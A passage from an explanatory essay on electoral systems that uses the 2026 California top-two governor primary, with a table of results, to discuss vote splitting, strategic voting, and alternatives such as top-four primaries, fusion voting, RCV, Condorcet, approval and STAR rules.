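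The polls gave some grounds for worry. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California Democratic chair warns crowded governor race could hand GOP a top-two* reported a February survey with the Republicans Steve Hilton at 17 percent and Chad Bianco at 14, tied with the leading Democrat, Eric Swalwell. Swalwell left the race in April, and later that month the party's own tracking poll had the two Republicans in front with 16 and 14 percent (Stocktonia, 2026).

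By June 1 the fear had reversed. The Blaze's *'Doomsday scenario'* (2026) reported that Hilton was urging Bianco to drop out so that two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, would not take both places. These are the primary results from Santa Monica Daily Press' *Election Results* (2026):

| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier Becerra | Democratic | 2,590,958 | 28.1% |
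| Steve Hilton | Republican | 2,276,271 | 24.7% |
| Tom Steyer | Democratic | 2,109,984 | 22.9% |
| Chad Bianco | Republican | 941,323 | 10.2% |
| Katie Porter | Democratic | 403,822 | 4.4% |
| Matt Mahan | Democratic | 327,477 | 3.5% |
| 55 others | Various | 584,123 | 6.3% |

The Democrats were never close to missing the final. Bianco finished more than 1.1 million votes behind Steyer. Becerra beat Hilton in November (Trageser, 2026, *Xavier Becerra beats Trump-backed Steve Hilton in California governor's race*).

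The danger was still real. The four leading Democrats together won 58.9 percent of the vote, and the two leading Republicans won 34.9 percent. If each group had divided its votes evenly, each Democrat would have had about 14.7 percent and each Republican about 17.4, and both Republicans would have advanced. The Democrats avoided this because their voters concentrated on two candidates, while most Republicans chose Hilton.

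Some Democrats may have deserted their favorites to make that happen. The political scientist Andrew Sinclair told CalMatters that fear of missing the final may have led a decisive number to vote strategically. CFJC Today reported that many Democrats held their ballots until the last days, which would have let them see who was ahead. Porter's fall from 10 percent in February to 4.4 percent fits strategic voting, but some of her supporters may have changed their minds.

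Republicans came closer to missing the final than Democrats did. Steyer finished 166,287 votes behind Hilton. Without Porter in the race, Steyer would have needed to lead Hilton by more than 41 percentage points among her voters to overtake him. That lead was possible if Porter's voters had split evenly between Becerra and Steyer, with hardly any choosing Hilton. Porter may therefore have decided who reached the final, but there is no evidence that she changed who became governor, since Steyer would also have had to beat Becerra in November.

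The scare has encouraged efforts to replace the system. Gotta (2026) reported in *Effort to repeal California’s top-two 'jungle' primary system is closer to qualifying* that supporters of party primaries could begin collecting signatures for a 2028 vote. Party primaries would guarantee each major party a place in November. But they would also bring back vote splitting within each party's primary, as happened to the Republicans in 2016, and allow minor candidates to be spoilers in the general election.

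### Top-four primaries and fusion voting

Other Californians want to copy Alaska's top-four system, which Alaskans approved in 2020 and have since voted twice to keep (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). Under that system, a party's strongest candidate is much less likely to miss the final, because four opponents would have to finish ahead. In California, Becerra, Hilton, Steyer and Bianco would all have advanced.

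A top-four primary doesn't solve the center squeeze, because the final still uses RCV. Using a Condorcet rule in the final would solve the squeeze among the finalists, but it wouldn't help candidates eliminated in the primary. Mahan, a moderate Democrat who criticized extremism on both sides, finished sixth in California's primary. Even if most voters had preferred Mahan to each rival, Mahan would have missed the final under both a top-four primary and the top-three version that Foley and Maskin propose.

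Fusion voting adds together the votes that a candidate receives as the nominee of several parties. In the 49-48-3 example, the minor party could nominate M2 instead of m. Its supporters would vote for M2 on the party's line, and M2 would win 51 to 49. Those voters could show support for the party without spoiling the election, and the party could point to its 3 percent of the vote when bargaining with M2.

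Fusion works only if the minor party agrees to support somebody else's candidate. Its voters then lose the chance to vote for m, and a party that dislikes both major candidates may prefer to run its own. Fusion helps even less with strong spoilers, who usually run because they think they can win. In Montana, the Democrats could have used it to nominate Bodnar alongside another party or group, but Bankhead had already won their nomination and refused to withdraw.

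The table below compares the rules. For rated ballots, the two spoiler columns assume that voters would not change their marks when a candidate leaves.

| Rule | Weak spoilers | Strong spoilers | Favorite betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Common in close races | Common in close races | Often useful |
| Plurality with fusion | Avoidable if the minor party backs a major candidate | Remain if both rivals run | Often useful if both rivals run |
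| Top-two primary | Can change who reaches the final | Can change who reaches the final | Often useful in a crowded primary |
| RCV | Mostly prevented | Possible, especially in a center squeeze | Sometimes useful, but hard to foresee |
| Top-four primary with RCV | Mostly prevented, but can affect fourth place in the primary | Possible, as under RCV | Sometimes useful, as under RCV |
| Condorcet rules | Only in a cycle | Only in a cycle | Useful in some cycles, or combined with burying |
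| Approval and score | None, but voters might change their marks | None, but voters might change their marks | Never necessary |
| STAR | Unlikely, since only the losing finalist can be one | Possible | Sometimes useful |
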